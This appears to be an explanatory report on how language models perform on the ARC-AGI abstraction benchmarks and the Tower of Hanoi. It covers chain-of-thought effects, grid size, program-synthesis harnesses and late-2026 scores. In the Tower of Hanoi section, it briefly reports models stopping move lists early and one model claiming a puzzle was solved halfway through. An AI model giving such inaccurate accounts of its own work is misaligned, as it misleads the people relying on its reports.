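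DeepSeek's models allow the closest comparison between prompted and trained chain of thought, because the reasoning model R1 and the ordinary V3 share a base model. Of the 149 MiniARC tasks, V3 solved 41 when it answered directly and 23 when prompted to reason, while R1 solved 43. Trained reasoning avoided the drop seen with prompting, but on these puzzles it was hardly better than answering directly. Across the three datasets on which Zheng and colleagues tested reasoning models, R1 and V3 also scored about the same (26.8% and 26.5%), though R1 used roughly 13 times as many tokens.

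R1, however, was an early reasoning model. It scored 15.8% on ARC's semi-private set, while the released o3 scored 41% even at low effort. The result for R1 is therefore a poor guide to how much trained reasoning can raise scores.

### Why prompted reasoning lowered the scores

One possible reason chain-of-thought reasoning lowers accuracy is that it puts more text between the examples and the answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. They also moved a model's written reasoning, without its final answer, from after the examples to before them. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of direct answering.

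On MiniARC, the models did better after reciting sonnets than after reasoning about the puzzle, even when the recitation was longer. The distance between the examples and the answer therefore cannot fully explain the results, and something in the reasoning itself lowered scores. To investigate, Zheng and colleagues separately tested whether models could state the rule behind a set of examples and whether they could apply the correct rule when given it. The models were worse at finding rules than at applying them.

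Even so, they sometimes gave a right answer after stating a wrong rule. Here is one of the puzzles, in which the rule is to keep everything after the first 0:

```
[81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89]             →  [41, 0, 89]
[43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22]            →  [22]
[20, 89, 0, 53, 73]                →  [53, 73]
[18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93]    →  ?
```

Llama 3.1 405B wrote that the function keeps numbers that follow a larger number. The program it wrote for this rule returns [89, 21, 53, 40] on the last list, but the model gave the correct answer, [53, 40, 93]. It had apparently picked up the pattern as it does when answering directly, without using its stated rule. Zheng and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning mixes this implicit ability with weak explicit guesses, which often lead to wrong answers.

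The finding applies to one way of prompting, in which the models had to put their reasoning into a single field of a structured reply and were given examples without worked reasoning. Reasoning chains on MiniARC averaged only about 420 tokens, which leaves little room to test one rule after another. On ARC, o3-preview used more than a hundred times as many tokens per sample.

### Where reasoning helps on other tasks

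*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of prompted reasoning more broadly, combining results from over 100 papers and running 14 models on 20 datasets. Prompted reasoning helped a lot with mathematics and logic and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Most of the gain came from carrying out symbolic steps more accurately, which dedicated solver software did better still. This fits the ARC results, since a model has to discover the procedure before accurate execution can help.

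Reasoning can also worsen models' performance on tasks where it worsens people's. Psychologists have found that people learn some patterns better when they don't try to put them into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six tasks that people do worse on when they deliberate. In one, which is close to an abstraction benchmark, the model sees strings generated by a hidden grammar and judges whether new strings follow it. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.5% when answering directly to 64.4% with a chain of thought. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%, while o1-preview, which was trained to reason before answering, scored only 57.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

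Models also did clearly worse with reasoning when they had to recognise faces or learn categories that contain exceptions. On the other three tasks, reasoning had mixed effects, including some gains. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning hurts models' performance when a task has the features that make deliberation harmful for people, but not when the harm to people comes from a limit that models don't share, such as a small working memory.

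Newer models still show these effects to some degree. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with reasoning length up to a point, then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues as showing that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped models understand what people meant but sometimes made them abandon a correct first answer about physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that moderate reasoning worked best on questions about other people's beliefs.

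Most of this evidence comes from outside abstraction benchmarks. Some of it is also only correlational, because models reason longer on harder problems, which they would fail more often anyway. On ARC, o3's wrong answers were longer than its right ones, but raising its reasoning effort still raised its score. The earlier finding that reasoning does not raise ARC scores no longer holds for newer models.

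### Whether more samples explain the jump

Chollet thought that o3-preview, unlike GPT-4o, could search among many chains of thought for a new combination that fits the task. On his account, an ordinary model only retrieves a procedure it has learned and applies it. He guessed that a second model guided o3's search by scoring the chains. Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who doubted that any such search took place and thought that a single language model writing text could account for the results. OpenAI has not published enough detail to settle this. The scores can still be checked against three less flattering explanations. The simplest is that o3-preview had more attempts.

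Going from 6 samples to 1,024 added 11.8 points to a score of 75.7%, or only about 1.6 points for each doubling of computation. ARC Prize did not report a run with a single sample, so it's unclear how much the first six contributed, though the voting example shows it could have been a lot.

But the released o3 scored 60.8% for 50 cents per task, so a model could score far above GPT-4o without as much sampling as the December tests used. Ordinary models can also gain from many attempts if something checks each one. GPT-4o reached 43% when the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had it write 2,048 programs per task and tested them on the examples. Voting has no such check and depends on the model producing the right grid fairly often.

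### Whether training on similar tasks explains it

A model trained on thousands of ARC-like puzzles may need much less reasoning to solve a new one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its third benchmark, describes how a developer could train a model this way without access to any private task. The model generates and solves new puzzles in ARC's style, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of puzzles, the private tasks would probably resemble puzzles the model had already practised on.

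The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with leading reasoning models, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of integers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC data in training, as expected given how widely the public tasks have circulated. But knowing the colour code does not mean knowing the answers to the semi-private tasks, and we cannot tell from the line how many similar puzzles the model had trained on. The line is also not evidence about o3, an older model from another company.

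The only known exposure of o3-preview to ARC-AGI-1 tasks was its training on 300 tasks from the training set. The released o3 was not directly trained on them and still scored 60.8%, so that training cannot account for most of the rise from 5%. It may account for some of the preview's 15-point lead, with six samples, over the released model at high effort.

### Whether larger grids explain it

Within days of the announcement, AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar offered another explanation in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. He sorted the 400 public evaluation tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids. Even older models did well on the smallest tasks, but every model before o3 struggled above about 512 cells. For o3-preview, the limit was perhaps 4,096. Most ARC tasks have around 1,000 cells, which is between those limits, so a steady improvement in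 handling large grids would suddenly make most of the benchmark solvable and look like a leap in reasoning.

Larger tasks might also have harder rules, but human results speak against this, because people's success rates did not depend on grid size. Bober-Irizar also tested the idea directly. He enlarged tasks by duplicating every row and column, which leaves the picture the same but quadruples the number of cells. Two rows of the miniature puzzle from the first section would become:

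```
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
4 4 0 0   →    0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
               4 4 4 4 0 0 0 0
               4 4 4 4 0 0 0 0
```

OpenAI's o1-mini solved only 8 of 39 enlarged tasks (21%), although it had solved the original version of each. Chance variation between runs cannot explain a drop this large, because when Bober-Irizar repeated the 57 tasks that o1-mini had solved in ARC Prize's tests, the model solved 39 of them (68%) again on the first try.

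The text format is a likely reason. A person sees at once that one cell is directly above another, but when the grid is written row by row, up to 29 other numbers may lie between the two. Bober-Irizar reports earlier work in which models scored up to twice as high when they could also read the grids column by column. In several of o3-preview's failures, the answer seemed to follow the right idea but left out a row or was a grid of the wrong size.

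This explains well why the score rose so abruptly. It also means that ARC probably understated how well earlier models could infer rules. However, it conflicts less with the view that trained reasoning raised the score than the title of Bober-Irizar's post suggests. A long chain of thought lets a model copy out parts of a grid, list the objects in it and check its answer row by row, so training to reason may itself improve how a model handles large grids. Bober-Irizar could not run the enlarged tasks on o3, which would have shown whether it had overcome the problem or still failed on larger grids.

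Of the three explanations, grid size has the best direct evidence. Extra samples and practice on ARC tasks probably raised o3-preview's score too, but the released model, which had neither the December budget nor direct training on ARC, still did far better than GPT-4o. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite another year and a half of progress and ample opportunity to learn from public ARC data. This suggests that training models to reason was necessary for the jump.

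### ARC-AGI-1 scores in late 2026

Leading models now score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and three of Google's Gemini 4 models at 98.5%. The same models score between 91.3% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Extra reasoning effort no longer makes much difference on ARC-AGI-1 once a model's score is near 100%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% at both high and maximum effort. On the 400 public tasks, the results differed on only one, which the model solved at high effort but not at maximum. Maximum effort still added about two points on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

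ARC-AGI-1 still distinguishes between weaker models. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% in October 2026, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7%, only a few points above o1-preview's result two years earlier.

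## Writing and testing programs to solve ARC grid puzzles

In June 2024, six months before o3-preview, Ryan Greenblatt built a solver that raised GPT-4o's score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks from 5% to 43%. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes an early version. The solver is a form of program synthesis, which Chollet had recommended for ARC, and uses a language model to write the programs.

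### From examples to a tested program

Solvers of this kind differ in detail, but most go through the same steps:

1. Describe the grids to the model as integers, images or both.
2. Have the model write candidate programs that turn an input grid into an output grid.
3. Run each program on the example inputs and compare the results with the known outputs.
4. Discard the programs that fail, or show the model their mistakes and ask for a repair.
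5. Choose among the programs that reproduce every example.
6. Run the chosen program on the test grid and submit the result.

For the miniature puzzle from the first section, the mistaken guess that everything moves one column to the right looks like this in Python:

```
def transform(grid):
    return [[0] + row[:-1] for row in grid]
```

When this program fails on the second example, the harness can show the model that the middle row should have been 0 0 6 (6 is magenta) and came out as 0 6 0. A repaired program, which passes both examples, repeats the move until a coloured cell reaches the last column:

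```
def transform(grid):
    while all(row[-1] == 0 for row in grid):
        grid = [[0] + row[:-1] for row in grid]
    return grid
```

In step 3, the harness can test any number of programs on the task's solved examples without using up one of the attempts that ARC allows. A grid that the model writes directly can't be checked in this way, because the solver has no correct test output to compare it with. The examples can largely replace the oracle that pass@k assumes, which is why writing thousands of programs is useful.

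### Programs that pass the examples and fail the test

A program can pass all of a task's examples and still be wrong, since many different rules can fit three pairs of grids. *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes a task in which a red line divides each example grid, with a pattern to its left. One of the test grids has a yellow line that stops short of the full height, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for a red line passes all the examples but won't find one in these test grids. People quickly see that the colour and the side don't matter, but testing on the examples doesn't penalise a program for relying on them.

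Estimates of how often a program fits the examples but fails the test vary widely. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that about 9% of the programs that fitted the examples gave a wrong test output. *From Reasoning to Generalization* (Lei, Ehinger and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on the 400 public evaluation tasks, with up to 12 tries per task. The model found a program that passed the examples on 52.5% of the tasks, but the program also solved the test on only 31.75%, so about two in five of these programs were wrong. The estimates differ partly because Li and colleagues counted every passing program, and easy tasks produce many of those, while Lei and colleagues counted one per task.

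Lei and colleagues also had o3-mini write a plan in words before the code. With a plan, fewer than one in five of the programs that passed the examples were wrong, but the model passed the examples less often. Its overall test score was 30.75%, compared with 32.5% without a plan.

A solver can reduce false positives when it chooses among the programs that pass the examples. One method is to take a majority vote on their test outputs. About half of the false positives that Li and colleagues found were on tasks where most of the passing programs gave the right answer, so a vote would have removed them. Imbue instead scores each program, with 90% of the weight on its performance on the examples. Another 7% depends on a reasoning model's judgement of whether the program suits the test inputs, which the solver is allowed to see. The last 3% favours short code with few fixed numbers and colours.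 Imbue found that simpler programs were only slightly more likely to be right, which fits Chollet's warning against trusting the simplest one.

### How many programs to write

Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability *p* each time, independently of its other tries. The chance that at least one of *n* programs is correct is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 0.1% of the programs are correct, this gives:

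| Programs written | Chance that at least one is correct |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 8,000 | 99.97% |

If one in 1,000 of the programs a model writes for a task is correct, 8,000 programs will almost always include a correct one, and the model can solve the task as long as testing identifies it. The chance of including a correct program falls to 7.7% if only one in 100,000 is correct.

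The chance of solving a task thus rises from near zero to near one as *n* grows past 1/*p*. When a benchmark's tasks vary widely in difficulty, each doubling of *n* lets the solver complete more of them. Greenblatt measured a gain of about three percentage points per doubling. At that rate, more samples always help but soon become unaffordable. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, estimated that a solver like this one would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks.

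### Greenblatt's solver

Greenblatt gave GPT-4o each task as images and as text. The text included computed descriptions, such as lists of the connected shapes and, when the input and output were the same size, lists of the cells that changed. The prompts ran to about 30,000 tokens and contained handwritten examples of careful step-by-step reasoning. After the first round, the harness took the 12 most promising programs for each unsolved task and had GPT-4o write about 3,000 repairs. It then chose three grids to submit by a vote among the outputs of the programs that passed the examples.

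On a random sample of 100 public evaluation tasks, the score rose with each addition:

| Version | Programs per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, with repairs | about 8,000 | 50% |

The 50% has a standard error of five points, and it falls to 48% with two submissions instead of three. It should not be set directly against GPT-4o's 5%, which comes from the semi-private tasks. Chollet and colleagues report scores for both approaches on the same sets, from a later run in which the solver wrote 2,048 programs per task:

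| Task set | GPT-4o answering directly | GPT-4o with Greenblatt's solver |
|---|---|---|
| 400 public evaluation tasks | 9% | 42% |
| 100 semi-private tasks | 5% | 43% |

The direct scores allow one attempt and the solver's allow more, but an extra guess cannot explain a gap this large. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain it. A commenter under Greenblatt's post pointed out that GPT-4o's training data included the public tasks, yet the solver did just as well on the tasks that were not public. A more serious limitation is that the two conditions differ in nearly everything except the model. The solver had long prompts with worked examples, better descriptions of the grids, code execution and thousands of tries. The semi-private run also cost $40,000, or $400 per task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

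Greenblatt thought many of the remaining failures had little to do with reasoning. GPT-4o could not read the colours in an image of a grid larger than 12×12 cells, and its programs were often off by one row or column. Bober-Irizar also found that large grids held back the models of that time.

### Repairing a program or starting again

Repairing programs raised Greenblatt's score more than any other addition. Repairs solved about a fifth of the tasks still unsolved, and he estimated that without them the best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs to reach 50%.

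Later studies found less benefit from having models revise their programs. With at most 12 tries, o3-mini scored 32.5% when Lei and colleagues asked for a new program each time and 29.25% when they asked for repairs. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) describes a harness in which five copies of a model describe the pattern in English and another copy writes a program from their descriptions. Letting that copy revise the program after a failed example added only 0.75 points.

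Looking for a new rule helped more. In a second version of the harness, the copy that writes the program could send out new explorers when its current rule kept failing, and the score rose from 57.5% to 67.25%. Correcting the code does not help if the model has misunderstood the rule. Greenblatt's repairs may have worked better because there were thousands of them, spread over 12 different starting points, and because GPT-4o made many small coding errors.

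Moghe and Chin also checked whether their first harness lost tasks by picking the wrong program. Choosing programs by how well they fit the examples scored about 95% as high as a perfect choice among the same candidates would have, so the main difficulty was writing a correct program.

### Writing a program or predicting the grid

Greenblatt's results do not show that programs suit ARC better than direct answers, because his solver also changed many other things. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches more fairly by training copies of the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same artificial puzzles. Some copies learned to write a program, which the team calls induction, and others learned to write the output grid, which it calls transduction. To make the puzzles, the team wrote solutions to between 100 and 160 ARC training tasks by hand, then had larger language models vary and recombine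 them to produce as many as 400,000 new puzzles.

| Method | Public evaluation tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Programs, 20,000 per task, with a vote | 38.0% |
| Grids | 29.1% |
| Grids, with further training on each task's examples and re-ranking of answers | 43.0% |
| Programs first, grids if no program passes | 56.75% |

The combination did so much better because the two methods solved different tasks. In a first experiment, one method failed on most of the tasks that the other solved. Chance in training doesn't explain this difference, because when Li and colleagues trained many copies from different random starting points, copies that used the same method tended to solve the same tasks.

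Writing programs worked better for exact computation, such as counting, and for rules that combine several concepts. Predicting the output grid directly worked better for perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical, which are easy to make by eye but awkward to define in code.

Induction's score also depends heavily on the number of tries. In a lower-compute version with only a few hundred programs per task, it solved 14% of the public tasks, while predicting the grid still solved 32.25%. Writing programs would therefore look like the worse method in a test that allows few samples, but might look like the better one in a test that allows 20,000.

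Directly predicted answers can also be checked. If we rotate, mirror or recolour a whole puzzle, the correct answer changes in the same way, so the model should still give it a high probability. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, used this to rank candidate grids. They multiplied the probabilities that the model assigned to a candidate across the altered versions of the puzzle, so a candidate that was improbable in any version ranked lower. Their system solved 71.6% of the public evaluation tasks for about two cents each, without writing any programs. Unlike Greenblatt, they trained the model specifically for ARC, including on the examples of each test task.

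### Refinement systems on ARC-AGI-2

The harder rules of ARC-AGI-2 required more than generating many programs and repairing them once. ARC Prize (2025) named the "refinement loop" as the main theme of that year's results. In this loop, the system proposes a solution, tests it, feeds the errors back to the model and repeats until the solution gets every example right.

Jeremy Berman scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 by evolving Python programs, keeping the best ones and having a model revise or combine them. For ARC-AGI-2, he replaced the Python with English instructions because many of the new rules were so complex that code for them became long and brittle, as he explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025). xAI's Grok 4 wrote 30 sets of instructions per task. If none worked, it revised the best five separately and then wrote five more that combined them. The system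 scored 29.4% on the semi-private tasks, compared with a previous best of 25%.

A Python program can be checked on the examples for free, and it runs exactly as written. To check instructions in English, a model has to carry them out on each example, which costs money and can go wrong even when the instructions are right. Python also suited the puzzles better than Berman's account suggests. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists a system by Eric Pang that evolves Python programs and builds up a library of reusable ones. It scored 26.0% for $476 in the same month, while Berman's run cost $3,648.

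Better models soon raised these scores. ARC Prize verified a system by the start-up Poetiq that raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. Poetiq's system has the model write code, runs it, returns any errors to the model and combines several independent runs. In December 2025, Poetiq reported 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for less than $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That score is from the public tasks. Poetiq found in an analysis of ARC-AGI-1 that many models score higher on public tasks than on semi-private ones.

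Imbue ran one evolution harness, with the same prompts, on three models. All the scores are from the public tasks:

| Model | Plain | With code evolution | Cost per task with evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, gained the fewest points, but it could have gained at most 11.9. As a share of the plain model's failures, the gain was larger for stronger models, at 25% for Kimi, 42% for Gemini 3 Flash and 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

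### Interactive Python sessions

In the systems described so far, the designer decides when the model writes code and what is done with that code. In an interactive Python session, the model makes more of these decisions. It can run a line or two to count colours or cut out part of a grid, read the result, think further and run something else. The session keeps its variables in memory between runs.

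Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) compares three models with and without an interactive code session (a REPL) on the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The agent could also start up to nine copies of itself and give each one part of the problem. Symbolica tested the agent twice on each task and counted the task as solved if at least one answer was correct.

| Model | Plain | With Python session | Cost per task, plain | Cost per task, with session |
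|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0% | 85.3% | $3.81 | $6.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 70.3% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | 49.6% | $1.37 | $10.40 |

The gain for GPT-5.2 depends on how 13 tasks are counted. Symbolica's chart shows a plain score of 59.8% on 107 tasks, and a footnote gives 53.3% for all 120. Both figures equal 64 tasks' worth of correct answers, so the other 13 tasks added nothing to the score. The session added 17 points if GPT-5.2 tried those tasks and failed, but if it never returned an answer, as happened with o3 on ARC-AGI-1, part of that gain comes from avoiding a technical fault.

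The Opus 4.5 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Python either. The run without Python limited thinking to 32,000 tokens, while the run with Python used a setting that could allow up to 128,000, so some of the 21-point difference may come from longer reasoning.

The extra copies probably mattered less than the Python session. Symbolica cites an earlier study in which Chakravorty and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a similar session but no way to start copies. The model scored 68.3%, solving about two fewer tasks than with Symbolica's agent. Opus 4.5 rarely started copies, averaging 1.4 agents per attempt, including the first.

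### What the score credits

A score from such a system reflects the model, the search and the harness designer's work. Chollet and colleagues conclude that a search method can be scored only at a given compute budget. Several comparisons help separate the three contributions.

Search can solve a surprising number of ARC tasks without a language model. Programs that tried combinations of ready-made grid operations won the first ARC competition, in 2020, with a score of 20%. Together, all of that year's entries solved 49% of the private tasks, slightly more than the share of semi-private tasks that Greenblatt's solver solved. But people had chosen the operations with ARC in mind, so the designers deserve much of the credit for these results.

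Greenblatt's search had no such operations to build on. He argues that several thousand random Python programs would practically never include a solution, so GPT-4o must have learned something about each rule from the examples in its prompt. He presented this as evidence against Chollet's claim that language models do not learn anything new when they are run. A commenter under the post quotes Chollet, who saw the result as ordinary program synthesis, in which the model provides an intuition about where to look and running the code does the rest. The two largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether the model's part in it counts as learning, which scores cannot settle.

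The model's contribution shows when the harness stays the same. With Imbue's harness, scores ranged from 34.0% to 95.1% depending on the model, and the models kept the order they had without it. Moghe and Chin did the reverse and kept the model fixed. They used DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode switched off and did no training on ARC:

| Harness | Public ARC-AGI-1 tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One plain call | 15.5% |
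| One call with structured step-by-step reasoning | 30.0% |
| Explorers and a program writer | 57.5% |
| The same, with new exploration after failures | 67.25% |

The last version cost 62 cents per task. With a single call, DeepSeek V3.2 scored more than 50 points lower than the same weights did with help. A better model and a better-organised search also beat Greenblatt's score at a small fraction of the cost, which limits how much his large budget can explain.

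The designer's contribution to a score is the hardest to measure, because it is spread over prompts, grid descriptions and rules for choosing an answer. Greenblatt estimated that his first prompt would have needed about 43,000 programs to reach the 37% that the combined prompts reached with 5,120. By that estimate, a few days of work on the prompts had about the same effect as an eightfold increase in computing. Lei and colleagues added descriptions of objects, symmetries, counts and typical actions to their prompts, and all four models they tested gained between four and seven points. In these prompts, the designers supplied some of the core knowledge that Chollet expected solvers to have already.

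It therefore matters whether a harness works only on ARC. ARC Prize described 2025's refinement harnesses as domain-specific. When an observer objected that Poetiq's solver might not transfer to real applications, the company replied that the solver was specialised but the system that produced it was general. Symbolica says its strategy should carry over to any complex reasoning task because the model decides how to use Python. That is plausible for the Python session itself, but Symbolica tested the strategy only on ARC-AGI-2.

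### ARC-AGI-2 scores in late 2026

Models tested without these outside systems have since overtaken them. In ARC Prize's review of 2025, the best verified score for a commercial model on its own was 37.6%, by Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 54% for Poetiq's system. In ARC Prize's results up to 20 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 leads with 95.8%. None of the harnesses described here has scored higher, even on the public tasks.

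ARC Prize had predicted that general refinement methods would move "behind the API", into the products that companies sell as models. The rise in scores is consistent with that prediction, though better training could also explain it. A harness can now add at most about four points to the best model's score. Cheaper models have more room to improve. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% in October 2026, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9%.

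## Tower of Hanoi: listing the moves or writing a program

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. Unlike an ARC task, it gives the solver all its rules, so it is not an abstraction benchmark, but it set off a well-publicised dispute about answer formats. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, reported that reasoning models failed completely once the stack had more than a certain number of disks. Critics replied the same month that the models knew the solution and failed because they had to write out every move.

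### The puzzle and its shortest solution

All the disks start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can't reach the third peg until all the others are on the middle one. With *n* disks, the solver therefore moves the top *n* − 1 to the middle peg, moves the largest to the third, and then moves the *n* − 1 back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves this takes, then

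M(*n*) = 2 M(*n* − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1.

Seven disks take 127 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. Each extra disk roughly doubles the list of moves, but the program that prints the list stays the same:

```
def solve(n, source, target, spare):
    if n == 0:
        return
    solve(n - 1, source, spare, target)
    print(n, source, target)
    solve(n - 1, spare, target, source)
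```

### Apple's results

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to the third peg | 2^*n* − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (*n* + 1)^2 − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, with no actor near another agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
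| Blocks World | Restack *n* blocks in a given order | Grows roughly in line with *n* |

They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with the ordinary V3. They collected 25 answers for each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and did not let the models run code. The prompt asked for the complete list of moves. For three disks, a correct answer is:

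```
moves = [[1, 0, 2], [2, 0, 1], [1, 2, 1], [3, 0, 2],
         [1, 1, 0], [2, 1, 2], [1, 0, 2]]
```

Each triple gives the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to, with pegs numbered from 0. A simulator ran the moves in order. The solution did not have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed at nine.

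The models' reasoning grew longer with puzzle size, then became shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. The shortening was most pronounced in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on what reasoning models gain from more thinking. When they put the solution procedure in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

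### Output limits and shortened answers

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, which is over the token limit. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) assumes 8 tokens per move and also puts the maximum near 13 disks. It adds that the reasoning itself counts toward the token limit. The objection is correct for large stacks, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all results for more than 12 disks.

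The token limit does not explain the failures at eight or nine disks, because a nine-disk solution has 511 moves and takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and argues that models choose to stop early. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model stopped its list "to avoid making this too long". A grader cannot tell from an unfinished list alone whether the model could have continued.

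But many of the failures in Apple's tests were mistakes. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks around move 100 of 1,023. *BeyondBench* (2025), another evaluation of reasoning, gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model, on seven disks. The model's list was correct through move 22. Move 23 was an illegal move of disk 5, although the shortest solution moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered turn. The list ended at move 63 of 127 with a claim that the puzzle was solved.

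In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of answer length by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. In ten trials at each puzzle size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks, and its reasoning per request became shorter beyond that point. Answer length cannot be the only reason reasoning shrinks on large puzzles, though this does not show that the limit is fundamental.

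### Small errors in long answers

Rare slips add up over a long list of moves, as they do over the cells of a large ARC grid. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *m* moves right with probability *p*^*m*:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
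| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves is evidently applying the right method, but it would fail on ten disks almost two-thirds of the time. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the score falls from 88% with seven disks to 13% with eleven. On a chart this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the accuracy per move has not changed. R1's results are compatible with this pattern. Squaring its 18.2% success rate gives about 3%, and a model with a 3% success rate could easily fail all 25 attempts.

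Shojaee and colleagues reply that random sampling did not cause the collapse. R1 failed one disk earlier when they set its temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most probable token. But a temperature of zero removes only the randomness, so if the most probable next move is wrong, the model will make that mistake every time.

Their data on first errors support a better objection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made an error before move 50 with twelve. If its error rate per move were constant, the first error would not come earlier on a larger puzzle, so accumulated slips are probably only part of the explanation. The calculation still shows that a score of zero on a long list of moves is not, by itself, evidence that a model fails to understand the puzzle.

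### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Lawsen also found a mistake in the original study. Shojaee and colleagues had tested River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and counted them as failures. They have since restricted the analysis to five pairs or fewer. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs upward, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, and that the first error came as early as the fourth crossing.

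Lawsen writes that models received zeros for correctly recognising impossible puzzles. However, a model may call a puzzle impossible without having worked this out. Khan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini, without tools, sometimes declared solvable versions "logically impossible" too.

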